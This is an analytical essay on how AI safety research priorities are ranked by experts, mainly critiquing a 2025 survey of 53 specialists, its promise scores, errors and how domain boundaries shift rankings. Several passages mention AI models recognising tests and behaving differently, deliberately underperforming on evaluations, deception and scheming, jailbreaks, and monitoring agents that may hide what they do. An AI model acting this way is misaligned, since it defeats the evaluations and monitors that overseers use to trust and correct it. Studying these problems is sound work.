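# Expert Rankings of AI Research Priorities: How They Are Made, What They Say and How Funders Should Use Them

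## What it means to ask experts which AI research matters most

AI safety research is technical work aimed at keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund it, and they have to choose which areas to support. A foundation with $10 million to spend over two years may face several dozen candidates, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, building tools to monitor what an AI agent does on a company's network, and mathematical work on what safe behavior would mean for a machine. Nobody can look up how much harm each will prevent, because the research hasn't been done and much of the harm hasn't happened yet.

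Waiting for better data can also do harm. The first *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities drafted by a committee that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, notes that early measures against a new risk can turn out to be unnecessary or useless, but a society that waits for clear evidence may find itself unprepared or unable to respond in time. So funders decide with the evidence they have. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, warn that without guidance money may simply follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing style of research, crowding out less publicized work that would do more good. The obvious alternative is to ask people who know the field.

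### Expert elicitation and its usual forms

Expert elicitation means collecting and combining specialists' judgments by a set procedure when direct data are missing. The procedure distinguishes it from informally asking a few experts. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, divide it into seven steps: identify the type of uncertainty, fix the scope and format, select the experts, design the questions, prepare the session, collect the judgments, and possibly combine and report them. Formal methods arose in systems theory and decision analysis around the mid-twentieth century, and bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency have since used them. Knol and colleagues call the result a temporary summary of limited knowledge, which can serve as a provisional basis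 for policy until someone does the research.

Many elicitations are meant to produce a number. In one case that Knol and colleagues describe, Dutch researchers wanted to model how the bacterium *Campylobacter* spreads while a plant processes chicken carcasses. No experimental data existed for the model's coefficients, and the experts did not know enough to estimate them directly. The organizers therefore asked about quantities the experts were familiar with and calculated the coefficients from their answers.

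The same approach can be used to choose what to study. In Belgium, 19 environmental, policy and social experts assessed nine "hot spots" as candidate sites for human biomonitoring, which measures pollutants in people's bodies. Each expert judged only within their own field, according to *Opening the research agenda for selection of hot spots for human biomonitoring*.

Most efforts to collect expert judgments about AI take one of three forms. The simplest is a rating survey, in which each expert scores a list of items alone and the organizers average the scores. In a survey by O'Brien and colleagues, 53 specialists scored areas of safety research from a list of 105.

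A Delphi study is a survey in rounds, in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds about 24 risks from AI. In each round the experts gave ratings and reasons, read those of their peers, and could then change their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous name or a confident majority to sway the group. Some experts seem to disagree only because they have read a definition differently, and a second round gives them a chance to clear that up, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to be real.

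The third form is a conference that drafts a consensus document, which lists priorities its contributors accept without scoring or ranking them. The current example is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute. The organizers sent a draft to a steering committee and to all the participants in a two-day meeting in May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries, and revised it through several rounds of written and spoken comments.

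A consensus document can describe in more detail than a questionnaire what a field has achieved, where it is stuck and which problems are open, but it tends to leave out minority views. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, on two flame retardants, notes that elicitation often finds a broader range of opinion than consensus documents report, because it includes opinions held by only one or two people. Funders also cannot get a ranking of priorities from a consensus document. Singapore AISI names some priorities as especially pressing after the past year's developments, but it does not specify whether, for instance, better tests of cyber capabilities should come before better monitoring of agents.

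### Three different questions

Organizers ask panels of AI experts at least three different questions, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

One question is how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. When Saeri and colleagues asked this, their panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. Regulators can use such answers to decide where to look, but funders can't choose research from them alone, because they don't show whether research would reduce the harm. The same panel put "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to release unsafe systems, among the five most severe risks. It is far from obvious what a technical laboratory could do about that, while a less severe harm might be cheap to fix.

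Another question is how much safety research there should be in total. An expert who answers "much more than now" is supporting a bigger budget, but not saying how to divide it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the few earlier published surveys of experts either covered governance practices or measured general attitudes to "AI safety" as a whole.

A ranking of research priorities has to answer the remaining question of which research should come first, given a fixed sum. Two experts can agree that an engineered pandemic is the gravest danger and that safety budgets should double, yet disagree about whether the next grant should go to testing how well AI models answer questions about viruses or to better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

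### The main kinds of research

Some acquaintance with the candidates is necessary to follow any ranking of them.

*Dangerous-capability evaluations* test whether a model can do things that would help cause mass harm, such as breaking into computer systems, assisting with chemical or biological weapons, or deceiving people. One type, the "uplift study", compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. Singapore AISI reports that some models now recognize when they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which has made the work harder.

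*Interpretability* research looks inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. For example, if researchers can identify what a model internally treats as true, they can tell a lie from an honest mistake, which the output alone may not reveal. The *Singapore Consensus* lists better interpretability methods among its priorities, with the requirement that they outperform simpler methods that don't look inside the model.

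An AI agent is a system that makes plans and carries them out over many steps, using files, websites or other programs, with little or no human supervision. Researchers working on *oversight of AI agents* develop automated tools to track what an agent does, and ways to step in while it is running.

*Robustness* means behaving as intended under a wide range of conditions, including when given inputs designed to make the system fail. The best-known failures are "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to give instructions its developer meant it to refuse. Singapore AISI cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems.

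A model's weights are the numbers that its training produces, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. *Security of model weights* is work on preventing their theft, for instance by managing encryption keys or isolating the computers on which the model runs. When developers publish a model's weights, users can trivially disable external safeguards and retrain the model as they like. A thief could do the same with stolen weights.

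*Multi-agent safety* concerns what happens when many AI systems interact. Agents may collude, fail to coordinate, or pass an error from one to the next. Both editions of the Singapore document give the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, because those cars do not drive quite like people.

Most researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI behave as intended. *Alignment theory* approaches this with mathematics and concepts more than with experiments on current models. It includes attempts to prove that a system meets a safety requirement, and work on "embedded agency", the puzzle of how an agent can reason about a world that includes the agent itself.

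Researchers in *societal resilience* assume that some harm will get past all of the above, and study how society can absorb it. Examples include faster repair of software flaws in critical infrastructure, screening of DNA orders, and shared systems for reporting incidents. The topic was a subsection in the 2025 edition of the Singapore document. The drafters made it one of four main parts in 2026, after a year of growing misuse.

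### From a ranking to a budget

Those who collect expert priorities generally want them to move money. Singapore AISI hopes that its consensus will inform research funding. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which published the survey of 53 specialists, is more direct. According to the summary page for IAPS's *Expert Survey*, the rankings may support decisions about where to deploy resources, and the U.S. government, through Congress or its science agencies, should think about paying directly for the areas that came out on top. O'Brien and colleagues themselves ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many, so the full-strength version of the argument goes further than they do. It runs like this:

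1. The field of AI safety research divides into comparable domains.
2. The ratings measure what extra money would achieve in each domain.
3. The raters are the people who know, and they judge fairly.
4. Their combined ratings give a stable order.
5. Their judgments foretell results.

Therefore, extra money should go to the domains at the top of the list.

Suppose the foundation with $10 million wants to use a panel's ranking to choose a grant, and the panel has put oversight of AI agents first and alignment theory last.

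A research domain is a named area of research that raters judge as one item. Premise 1 is that a funder can tell the work in one domain, such as "oversight of AI agents", from the work in neighboring domains, and that the domains are similar enough to compare their scores. The list is meaningful only if both conditions hold.

Premise 2 is that a score of the kind O'Brien and colleagues use tracks how much good the foundation's *next* $10 million would do. Their "promise score" for a domain is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating. Importance is how much harm the world would avoid if researchers solved the domain's main problems and people used the solutions. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra money or work would bring.

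Premise 3 contains two conditions, and a panel could meet either one without the other. The panelists must have the relevant knowledge, and they must report what they believe about each domain without tilting the scores toward, say, the work that pays their salaries.

In premise 4, a stable order is one that would stay roughly the same if another panel of equally qualified people did the scoring, or if the same scores were combined in another sensible way. Agent oversight would still rank near the top, and alignment theory near the bottom.

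Premise 5 predicts that the domains experts rank highest will deliver more, once funded, than those they rank lowest. This does not follow from the other four premises. Experts may know the current state of a field thoroughly, score it honestly and agree almost perfectly, and still be wrong about which domains will deliver more.

The conclusion applies to money that has not yet been committed. For the foundation, it means using that money to fund agent oversight before alignment theory. It does not require researchers working on lower-ranked topics to stop, and it does not determine how large the budget should be.

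## The 2025 survey of 53 specialists on 105 research areas

A foundation that wants to follow expert opinion on technical safety research has one detailed ranking of the whole field, which O'Brien and colleagues published in May 2025. It was the first attempt to quantify expert judgment across a comprehensive list of technical topics. Several earlier overviews had described the field at length without ranking its parts.

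### The 2023 survey that served as a model

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed their method from *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do to reduce risk. The survey used "AGI" to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. Each respondent saw up to 50 statements about what AGI companies should do and rated their agreement on a five-point Likert scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2), or chose "I don't know". Half of the respondents finished in 11 minutes or less.

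Of the 50 practices, 49 had majority support. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices reached 98% agreement, including dangerous-capability evaluations, third-party audits and "red teaming", in which people attack a system to find its faults. The least popular practice, notifying rival companies before releasing a powerful model, averaged 0.4, still above neutral. Company employees agreed most, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 for academics, which is a little surprising because their employers would bear the cost.

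The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research papers, later commissioned two reviews of this survey, and both reviewers rated it highly. One pointed out that some statements came from the companies' own practices, so the companies' agreement with them was unsurprising. The other noted that the items measure agreement in principle and leave out the tradeoffs that real governance involves. Schuett and colleagues also suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement.

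The 2023 results are therefore useful for identifying worthwhile work, but they are a poor guide to what a company with limited staff should do first. O'Brien and colleagues kept the agreement scale but added a second statement that specified a sum of money, so a rater could call a sub-area vital and still doubt that a grant would produce any progress. This is a real improvement, but only a partial one, because raters still judged every sub-area separately and never had to choose between two of them.

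### The list and the raters

The 105 sub-areas fall into 20 categories. O'Brien and colleagues started mainly from Usman Anwar and colleagues' 2024 review of open problems in the safety of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. They kept topics that involved technical work on the model or its immediate surroundings, including the hardware it runs on and the tools that monitor it. They excluded policy, governance and social questions.

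In late October and November 2024, the authors reviewed the draft with about 15 experts, who suggested additions, cuts and rewordings. In December they tested the questionnaire on a small group. They acknowledge that their own judgment shaped the final list and may have biased it. Respondents later proposed 16 further research directions, so at least some of them thought the list was incomplete. The meaning of the scores also depends on how finely the authors divided each topic.

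To find raters, the researchers looked up papers that exemplified each sub-area and invited the first authors and some co-authors. They found more names through literature searches and recommendations. They wrote to 470 people on December 21, 2024, and sent three reminders in January. In late February, they approached another 45 specialists in categories that few people had rated. When the survey closed on March 4, 2025, 53 of the 515 people invited had assessed at least one sub-area.

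Each respondent chose one or more of the 20 categories to match their expertise, then rated the three to seven sub-areas in each, which took about ten minutes per category. They could skip any sub-area they didn't know well. This way, a hardware engineer didn't have to guess about the psychology of deceptive chatbots. But different people scored different parts of the list, and nothing in the design ensures that an "agree" from the hardware engineers means the same as an "agree" from the alignment theorists.

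Of the 43 respondents who described themselves, 84% gave machine learning or computer science as their main field and 7% gave public policy. Roughly half worked in academia, and one was primarily affiliated with a government. The most common level of experience was five to ten years.

The two surveys had almost the same number of respondents, but the 2025 survey collected far fewer answers on each item. Schuett and colleagues collected 2,285 ratings on 50 statements, or about 46 per statement. O'Brien and colleagues collected 546 assessments of 105 sub-areas, or about five per sub-area.

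### The two statements and the promise score

Respondents read a short description of each sub-area and then two statements, which they answered on a Likert scale coded 1 to 5.

To rate importance, the specialists judged the statement that resolving a sub-area's core challenges and implementing the resulting solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. The survey defined severe harm as "loss of >100 lives or >$10 billion in economic impact".

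To rate tractability, they judged the statement that an additional $10 million or so, spent on the sub-area over two years, would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on its main problems.

The first statement is about how much it would matter if researchers fully solved an area, and the second is about whether $10 million would produce measurable progress. An area can therefore get top marks on both even if $10 million would not avert much harm.

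Nine raters gave oversight and monitoring of LLM agents a mean importance of 4.67 and a mean tractability of 4.22, so its promise score, the product of the two, is 19.70 out of 25.

O'Brien and colleagues left out any sub-area with fewer than three ratings on either statement. This removed 29 of the 105, leaving 76 in the published ranking. It eliminated five entire categories (fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than LLMs), as well as evaluations of whether a model can carry out AI research by itself. Funders should not read a missing score as a low rank, because it means only that few respondents chose the category or answered the question.

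### What came out on top

| Rank | Sub-area | Promise score | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
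| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 6 | Detecting and addressing latent or previously unmeasured capabilities | 18.59 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
| 7 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 18.35 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 18.29 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities | 18.06 | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
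| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 18.00 | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) |
| 11 | Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 17.63 | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) |
| 12 | Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 17.50 | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 17.50 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| 14 | Evaluation methodology and metrics | 17.40 | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) |
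| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 17.00 | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) |

The top-ranked area, "emergence and task-specific scaling patterns", tries to forecast which new abilities will appear as developers make models larger. Six of the next eight areas measure dangerous capabilities, including those involving biological weapons, cyberattacks and deliberate underperformance on tests. All six sub-areas of multi-agent safety also ranked in the top 18.

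The numbers of raters, in parentheses, matter as much as the scores. Three people rated the importance of the top-ranked sub-area. Eight of the 15 importance scores come from three or four people, so small differences between neighboring ranks mean little. The best-supported entry, in sixth place, covers latent capabilities, which are harmful abilities that a model has but ordinary tests miss. All 16 of its raters must have answered "agree" or "strongly agree" on tractability, because no other combination of answers produces the published mean and variance.

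### What came out at the bottom

The lowest-ranked area was "optimization and loss landscape analysis", which studies the mathematics of how a network's errors shrink during training. It scored 4.67, with 2.00 for importance and 2.33 for tractability. The two topics ranked just above it are also in deep learning theory, and that category's fourth topic ranked 68th. Each had three raters, so these ranks are no better supported than those at the top.

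O'Brien and colleagues conclude that theoretical approaches clustered at the bottom. That is true of deep learning theory, but the sub-areas closest to alignment theory, such as decision theory, embedded agency and formal verification, did somewhat better. They ranked between 45th and 72nd, with ten to twelve raters each. A foundation using the survey to choose between agent oversight and alignment theory would find agent oversight clearly higher, in 4th place, compared with 45th for the highest-ranked alignment theory sub-area.

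### Important but hard

Some sub-areas ranked low even though raters thought them very important. Access control and interface hardening, which limits who and what can reach a model's weights, averaged 4.75 on importance, the same as evaluating deception. But it finished 44th, while evaluating deception finished 3rd, because it scored only 2.75 on tractability, compared with 4.25 for evaluating deception.

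Supply-chain integrity, which means verifying that nobody has tampered with the hardware and software a model depends on, shows a similar gap (4.57 against 3.00). So do the security of model weights (4.50 against 3.25) and confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield a model while it runs (4.57 against 3.43). Six of the nine sub-areas that O'Brien and colleagues list as important but hard concern security, and two of the others concern understanding what happens inside a model.

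These low ranks apply to a budget of $10 million over two years, which can pay for a good deal of testing but covers little of the cost of designing secure chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their wording disadvantages expensive or slow research, and they suggest larger programs for it.

### Agreement and disagreement

O'Brien and colleagues also calculated the variance of the answers, a measure of spread that is zero when all raters give the same score. They averaged the variances for importance and tractability. Raters agreed most on latent capabilities, at 0.29, followed by multi-agent security, at 0.34. Validating interpretability methods, evaluation methodology and agent oversight came next, all between 0.44 and 0.47.

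At the other extreme was "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", which means designing AI systems whose safety can be proved. Its 12 raters gave it average scores of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, with variances of 2.63 and 2.97. The standard deviation for tractability was therefore about 1.7 points on a scale only four points wide. The average tractability score describes almost nobody's opinion, because some of these experts think the work very promising and others think it close to hopeless.

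Feature and circuit analysis, the branch of interpretability that traces what a model's internal parts do, came second at 2.56, and datacenter security came third at 2.21. Funders who see only the promise scores can't distinguish these contested topics from ones that everybody considers mediocre.

O'Brien and colleagues report a result that summaries often repeat: 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one research direction 4 or more for both importance and tractability. They take this as a strong signal for funders. The bar was low, however, because the average respondent assessed about ten sub-areas, all within categories of their own choosing, and needed to rate only one that highly. The finding shows, unsurprisingly, that specialists see useful work to do in their specialties.

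### What the raters wrote

Respondents could also comment, and some comments are more useful than the scores. One respondent worried that the safety benefits of the top-ranked work, on forecasting new capabilities, could be offset by the dual-use advances it would make possible. For example, if researchers learn which abilities appear at which scale, a developer can use that knowledge to decide what to build next. The importance statement covered only how much a solution would reduce harm, so the survey did not separately measure harm the research might cause. The same respondent advised supporting independent researchers or academic laboratories and giving them access to the most advanced models.

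Respondents thought extra money would help agent oversight a lot, but noted how much the work overlaps with ordinary surveillance. They wanted funders to favor monitoring arrangements outside direct government control.

The comments on latent capabilities included a warning that researchers may well find an ability they already suspect a model of having, but that an ability nobody has thought of could be much harder to find. Those who rated evaluation methodology were more optimistic. Several suggested borrowing from experimental psychology, for example by checking that a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

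Of the 31 respondents who favored the top-ranked work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five volunteered that the main obstacle was a lack of money for talented staff. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that this work is underfunded for its importance. They may be right, but the survey had no question about how much money any sub-area already receives.

### Errors in the published results

The most consequential mistake is that two of the top 15 sub-areas don't meet the survey's criterion for inclusion. O'Brien and colleagues write that these 15 are the sub-areas that averaged at least 4 on both scales, but "safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions" scored 3.86 for tractability and "mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning" scored 3.50. The second also appears in their table of important but hard research, so a reader could find it recommended both as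 a quick win and as a long-term bet.

Two sub-areas that pass the test are missing from the table. The 19th-ranked, "pluralistic value alignment", tries to accommodate several value systems in one AI system. The 16th-ranked, "transparency, information asymmetries, and communication protocols", is a multi-agent topic. It has the same averages as the 15th-ranked sub-area, 4.00 and 4.25, and missed the table only because it was listed second in the tie.

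Applying the stated rule correctly also gives 15 sub-areas, but the published table just lists the top 15 by promise score. The top ten are the same in both lists.

Other slips matter less for funding, although some of them make the results sound neater than they are:

| Topic | Statement in the text | What the paper's own figures give |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 10.6% | 10.3% (53 of 515) |
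| Sub-areas assessed per respondent | 5.2 on average | 10.3; the figure of 5.2 is the average number of assessments per sub-area |
| Rank of latent capabilities | 7th | 6th |
| Rank of evaluation methodology | 12th | 14th |
| Spread of answers on evaluation methodology | Second-lowest variance | Fourth-lowest |
| Sub-areas of strongest agreement that are also in the top 15 | Four of five | All five |
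| Hardware security topics among the ten most disputed | Three | Four |
| Categories with every sub-area in the top 30 | Multi-agent interactions and domain-specific evaluations | Multi-agent interactions and the science of evaluation; one domain-specific sub-area has no rank |

A rate of 10.6% would be correct for 500 invitations, so it may be based on an earlier count. The mistake about evaluation methodology probably has a similarly simple cause. The table of strongest agreement numbers its five entries from 1 to 5, starting with the *largest* variance, and evaluation methodology is number 2.

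These errors don't suggest that the underlying ratings are wrong. The full results in the appendix are consistent enough for a reader to catch the errors, so anyone who uses the survey should work from the appendix rather than the summary.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

O'Brien and colleagues had hoped for more than 53 respondents, and they say the sample limits what they can conclude about the wider community of experts. They invited specialists fairly evenly across the categories, but the responses were uneven. Because the survey was anonymous, they couldn't check whether people rated their own research higher. They also suspect that the many machine learning academics may have skewed the answers toward topics popular in that field.

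The ratings also reflect what the raters thought in the winter of 2024–25. Within months, O'Brien and colleagues noted that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had raised new safety questions. They proposed a "live" version of the survey with continuous updates and offered the 2025 edition as a template to improve on.

### Reuse and later work

The survey seems to have had no second edition or published outside critique by late 2026. Most of the visible reuse comes from IAPS, which published the survey, and from people connected with the institute.

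The survey was cited in policy advice before it was published. On March 14, 2025, ten days after the last answers arrived, IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) advised the White House science office on research priorities. It includes a table of five areas recommended for federal research, in wording that closely follows the survey's category descriptions, and a footnote cites the forthcoming survey along with two other IAPS studies. The first area in the table is hardware and infrastructure security. In the survey, the best sub-area of that category ranked 23rd and the rest ranked between 33rd and 61st. The advice clearly doesn't follow from the promise scores alone, but it need not contradict them, because a government can afford projects that $10 million would barely start.

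The recommendation in the fifth row covers the whole category on in-context learning, reasoning and scaling, but four of the category's seven sub-areas had too few ratings to be ranked.

A second submission, IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI* on the national plan for AI research and development, lists the survey among the institute's qualifications to give advice. It then sets out four goals, three of which resemble the survey's categories. The other, monitoring the AI capabilities of foreign adversaries, was not on the survey's list of 105 areas.

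In June 2025 a co-author of the survey went further, writing in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) that recent research has found "substantial expert consensus" on priority areas. The memo repeats several of the survey's category descriptions, and one of its three priorities is again hardware and infrastructure security. If Kraprayoon means the survey, "consensus" is the wrong word for that priority, since it contains four of the ten sub-areas on which raters disagreed most. The memo also proposes that two federal science agencies publish a yearly survey of priorities, which would at least produce newer data.

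O'Brien and colleagues also prepared a version for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, with "safety" replacing "reliability" in the title. Its abstract calls the respondents "53 diverse experts", which overstates the diversity of a group drawn heavily from computer science.

The large 2026 panel of Saeri and colleagues rated risks, not research, so its results can neither confirm nor overturn the ranking. The closest available check is *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), who interviewed senior figures in AI and cybersecurity and then held a workshop in which 14 participants refined and scored possible priorities. Seven more experts judged how difficult each would be to carry out. The organizers used these results to draw up two lists of ten priorities, one by importance and one by cost-effectiveness. They counted all the effort involved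 as cost, including coordination between organizations, and also considered how far others were already dealing with the problem.

Only two priorities appeared on both the importance and cost-effectiveness lists. Confidential computing ranked fourth on importance and a tamper-proof module for storing model weights ranked eighth, but neither was among the ten most cost-effective. Those places went mostly to cheaper projects, such as a shared library of security tools and a standard vocabulary. Gekker and colleagues covered only AI security and included policy measures that O'Brien and colleagues had excluded, so the two surveys' full lists aren't directly comparable. Still, a different panel using a different notion of cost also judged hardware protection important and hard, which makes it less likely that the 2025 result depended on a few raters or on the $10 million figure.

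## What counts as one research domain

A panel can rank only the items it is given. Before any of the 53 specialists saw a question, O'Brien and colleagues had decided which topics to count as one sub-area, which to count as several, and which to leave off the list. Premise 1 is that decisions like these produce domains that a funder can tell apart and compare.

Six of the survey's top ten sub-areas concern evaluation. O'Brien and colleagues read this as a preference among experts for practical evaluation over theory, but it also reflects how they drew up the list. Evaluation accounts for 13 of the 105 sub-areas, while tracking what AI agents do has only one. Nine of the 13 are in two categories devoted to evaluation, out of 20 categories in all. The other four, on multi-agent systems, agents' tools, the values a model encodes, and cyber threats, are in other categories.

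Splitting a subject into many sub-areas doesn't by itself put it at the top of the ranking. Hardware and infrastructure security has seven sub-areas, and none reached the top 20. The raters did think well of evaluation, whose 12 ranked sub-areas are all in the top 25. But the number of sub-areas limits how many of the top places a well-liked subject can fill.

Some of the top-ten areas cover nearly the same work. O'Brien and colleagues attached example publications to each sub-area, though respondents did not see them. One publication, a May 2024 update by the UK's AI Security Institute on its tests of advanced models, is an example for CBRN evaluations (ranked 2nd), cyber evaluations (5th) and quantifying cyber threats (9th). A funder who paid for another round of such tests could claim to support three top-ten areas with one grant.

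Blurred boundaries also affect the foundation that wants to fund agent oversight. Suppose a team asks it to fund a monitor for an agent that may be hiding what it does. The proposal fits "oversight and monitoring of LLM agents", which ranked 4th. It fits equally well under "control mechanisms for untrusted models", which ranked 15th and belongs to a different category. O'Brien and colleagues note an "important overlap" between the two. Datacenter security is an even harder case because its description includes secure enclaves, anomaly detection, encrypted computation and supply-chain verification, each of which is also listed as a separate sub-area.

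### Work without a rank

The list left out governance and social questions, which was reasonable because it already had 105 items. But the ranking doesn't show that cyber evaluations deserve money more than liability rules or the screening of DNA orders, because no rater compared them.

Another 29 sub-areas on the list attracted too few raters to be scored, including all 20 on fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Some of these are ordinary safety work. "Mitigating harmful outputs", which covers filters, red-teaming and training on human feedback, is in the ethics category, and auditing tools and watermarks for AI-generated text are under accountability. A robustness specialist who did not choose the ethics category could not rate output filters. "Mitigating harmful outputs" would probably have a score if O'Brien and colleagues had put it under robustness, where every sub-area drew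 enough raters.

Respondents also proposed 16 research directions of their own. No one yet knows where these would have ranked, but O'Brien and colleagues want a future survey to let respondents add areas.

### Splitting and merging

Five of the top ten sub-areas could be grouped as dangerous-capability evaluation: CBRN evaluations, evaluating deception, cyber evaluations, latent capabilities, and quantifying cyber threats. If the list had combined them into one sub-area, and raters had given it the average of the five promise scores (19.24), the areas ranked 11th to 14th would have moved into the top ten. Agent oversight would have risen from fourth to second with no change in its own ratings. Pooling all the individual ratings instead gives the combined sub-area a score of 18.96 and produces the same order.

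Agent oversight could be split into five domains while evaluation stays as it was: monitoring the code that agents run, the websites they visit, the messages they exchange and the purchases they make, plus tools for stopping agents. If each domain gets agent oversight's score of 19.70, the five take places four to eight.

| Place | Published list | Five evaluation areas merged | Agent oversight split into five |
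|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and scaling patterns | Emergence and scaling patterns | Emergence and scaling patterns |
| 2 | CBRN evaluations | Agent oversight | CBRN evaluations |
| 3 | Evaluating deception | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Evaluating deception |
| 4 | Agent oversight | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | Agent oversight: code |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | Multi-agent security | Agent oversight: websites |
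| 6 | Latent capabilities | Conflicts between values | Agent oversight: messages |
| 7 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | Safety in multi-agent interactions | Agent oversight: purchases |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | Limits of LLM reasoning | Agent oversight: stopping tools |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats | Validating interpretability methods | Cyber evaluations |
| 10 | Conflicts between values | Evaluation methodology | Latent capabilities |

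If the foundation gives $1 million to each of the top ten, evaluation gets $6 million and agent oversight gets $1 million under the published list. Evaluation gets $3 million after the merger, and agent oversight gets $5 million after the split.

Raters might not score a part the same as the whole. Solving a fifth of a problem averts less harm, so importance should fall, but $10 million goes further on a smaller problem, so tractability should rise. If importance fell and tractability rose by half a point each, the score would hardly change (19.68). If only importance fell, each part would score 17.59 and the five would take places 11 to 15, outside the top ten, so the foundation would give agent oversight nothing. The same view of agent oversight could therefore put five entries in the top ten, or one, or none, depending on whether the topic is split and how raters score the parts.

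Splitting a domain does harm mostly when people count how many places a subject holds in the ranking. If scores measured the good done per dollar, a funder could follow them and ignore that count. Splitting would then be harmless and even useful, because it would show which parts of the domain were worth more than others.

The survey's real results can also be grouped more coarsely, by averaging the promise scores of its 76 items within 15 categories. Domain-specific evaluation then ranks first (19.85), multi-agent interactions second (17.45) and the science of evaluation third (16.53). The category that contains agent oversight is fourth (16.00), and the one that contains alignment theory is 14th (10.69). The top-ranked sub-area, on forecasting new capabilities, loses most from the averaging. Its category ranks only fifth because it also includes the study of what the transformer design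 behind LLMs can and can't compute, which scored 8.56.

So evaluation's high rank is not just a result of splitting it into many narrow domains, and the foundation's choice between agent oversight and alignment theory holds even after the domains are drastically redrawn. Premise 1 holds well enough for broad contrasts like that one. It does not hold for the exact order within the top ten, and still less for how many of those ten places a subject occupies.

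### Domains that depend on each other

Raters scored each sub-area separately, but much safety research is useful mainly because it supports other safety research. The clearest example is interpretability's support for evaluation. Singapore AISI describes a test of a Claude 4.6 model by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model's output identified the situation as a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Some developers now supplement such tests by looking inside the model. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) gives two similar uses, checking whether "unlearning" has removed a dangerous ability and whether a model's written reasoning matches what it computes.

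The value of progress in one domain can depend on progress in another. Suppose better evaluations alone would avert 6 units of harm, better interpretability alone 1, and the two together 10. Better interpretability then averts 1 unit if evaluations stay as they are and 4 if they improve. The separate values add up to 7, so the other 3 units come only from improving both and can't be credited to either domain alone. Two domains can also duplicate each other's benefits. A filter and better training can each stop a chatbot from answering the same question about bioweapons, so once one works reliably, the other adds little.

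In the survey, validating interpretability methods ranked 13th, while feature and circuit analysis, which creates many of those methods, ranked 60th. This may be sensible. If researchers already have more methods than they can trust, the next dollar should go to checking them. But the low rank doesn't mean the field could do without feature and circuit analysis.

Experts can still rate dependent domains separately if they all assume that the other domains will continue at about their present level. That assumption is reasonable for a foundation making one grant, but much less so for a government program large enough to change several domains at once. The survey's importance statement didn't specify the state of the other domains, so two people could give different scores only because they made different assumptions about it. Where organizers suspect a strong link between two domains, they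 can add the pair to the list as an extra item.

### What makes one list better than another

Experts need a list of domains to rate, and any list must divide the field somewhere. Anybody can find fault with any classification, but some are more useful to a funder than others.

The most useful unit is one that a funder could pay for, so most proposals should fit only one item. The items should also be roughly equal in size. O'Brien and colleagues asked what $10 million would do for each sub-area, but their sub-areas ranged from tamper-evident seals and enclosures for hardware to "transparency."

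Raters should also have the same thing in mind. The sub-area on which they disagreed most, "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures", covers both AI that plans using an explicit model of the world and systems that consult a "Bayesian oracle" for safety guarantees. Some of the disagreement may have come from people rating different halves. This is hard to prove from the descriptions, though, because raters agreed closely on multi-agent security, whose description lists about half a dozen separate tasks.

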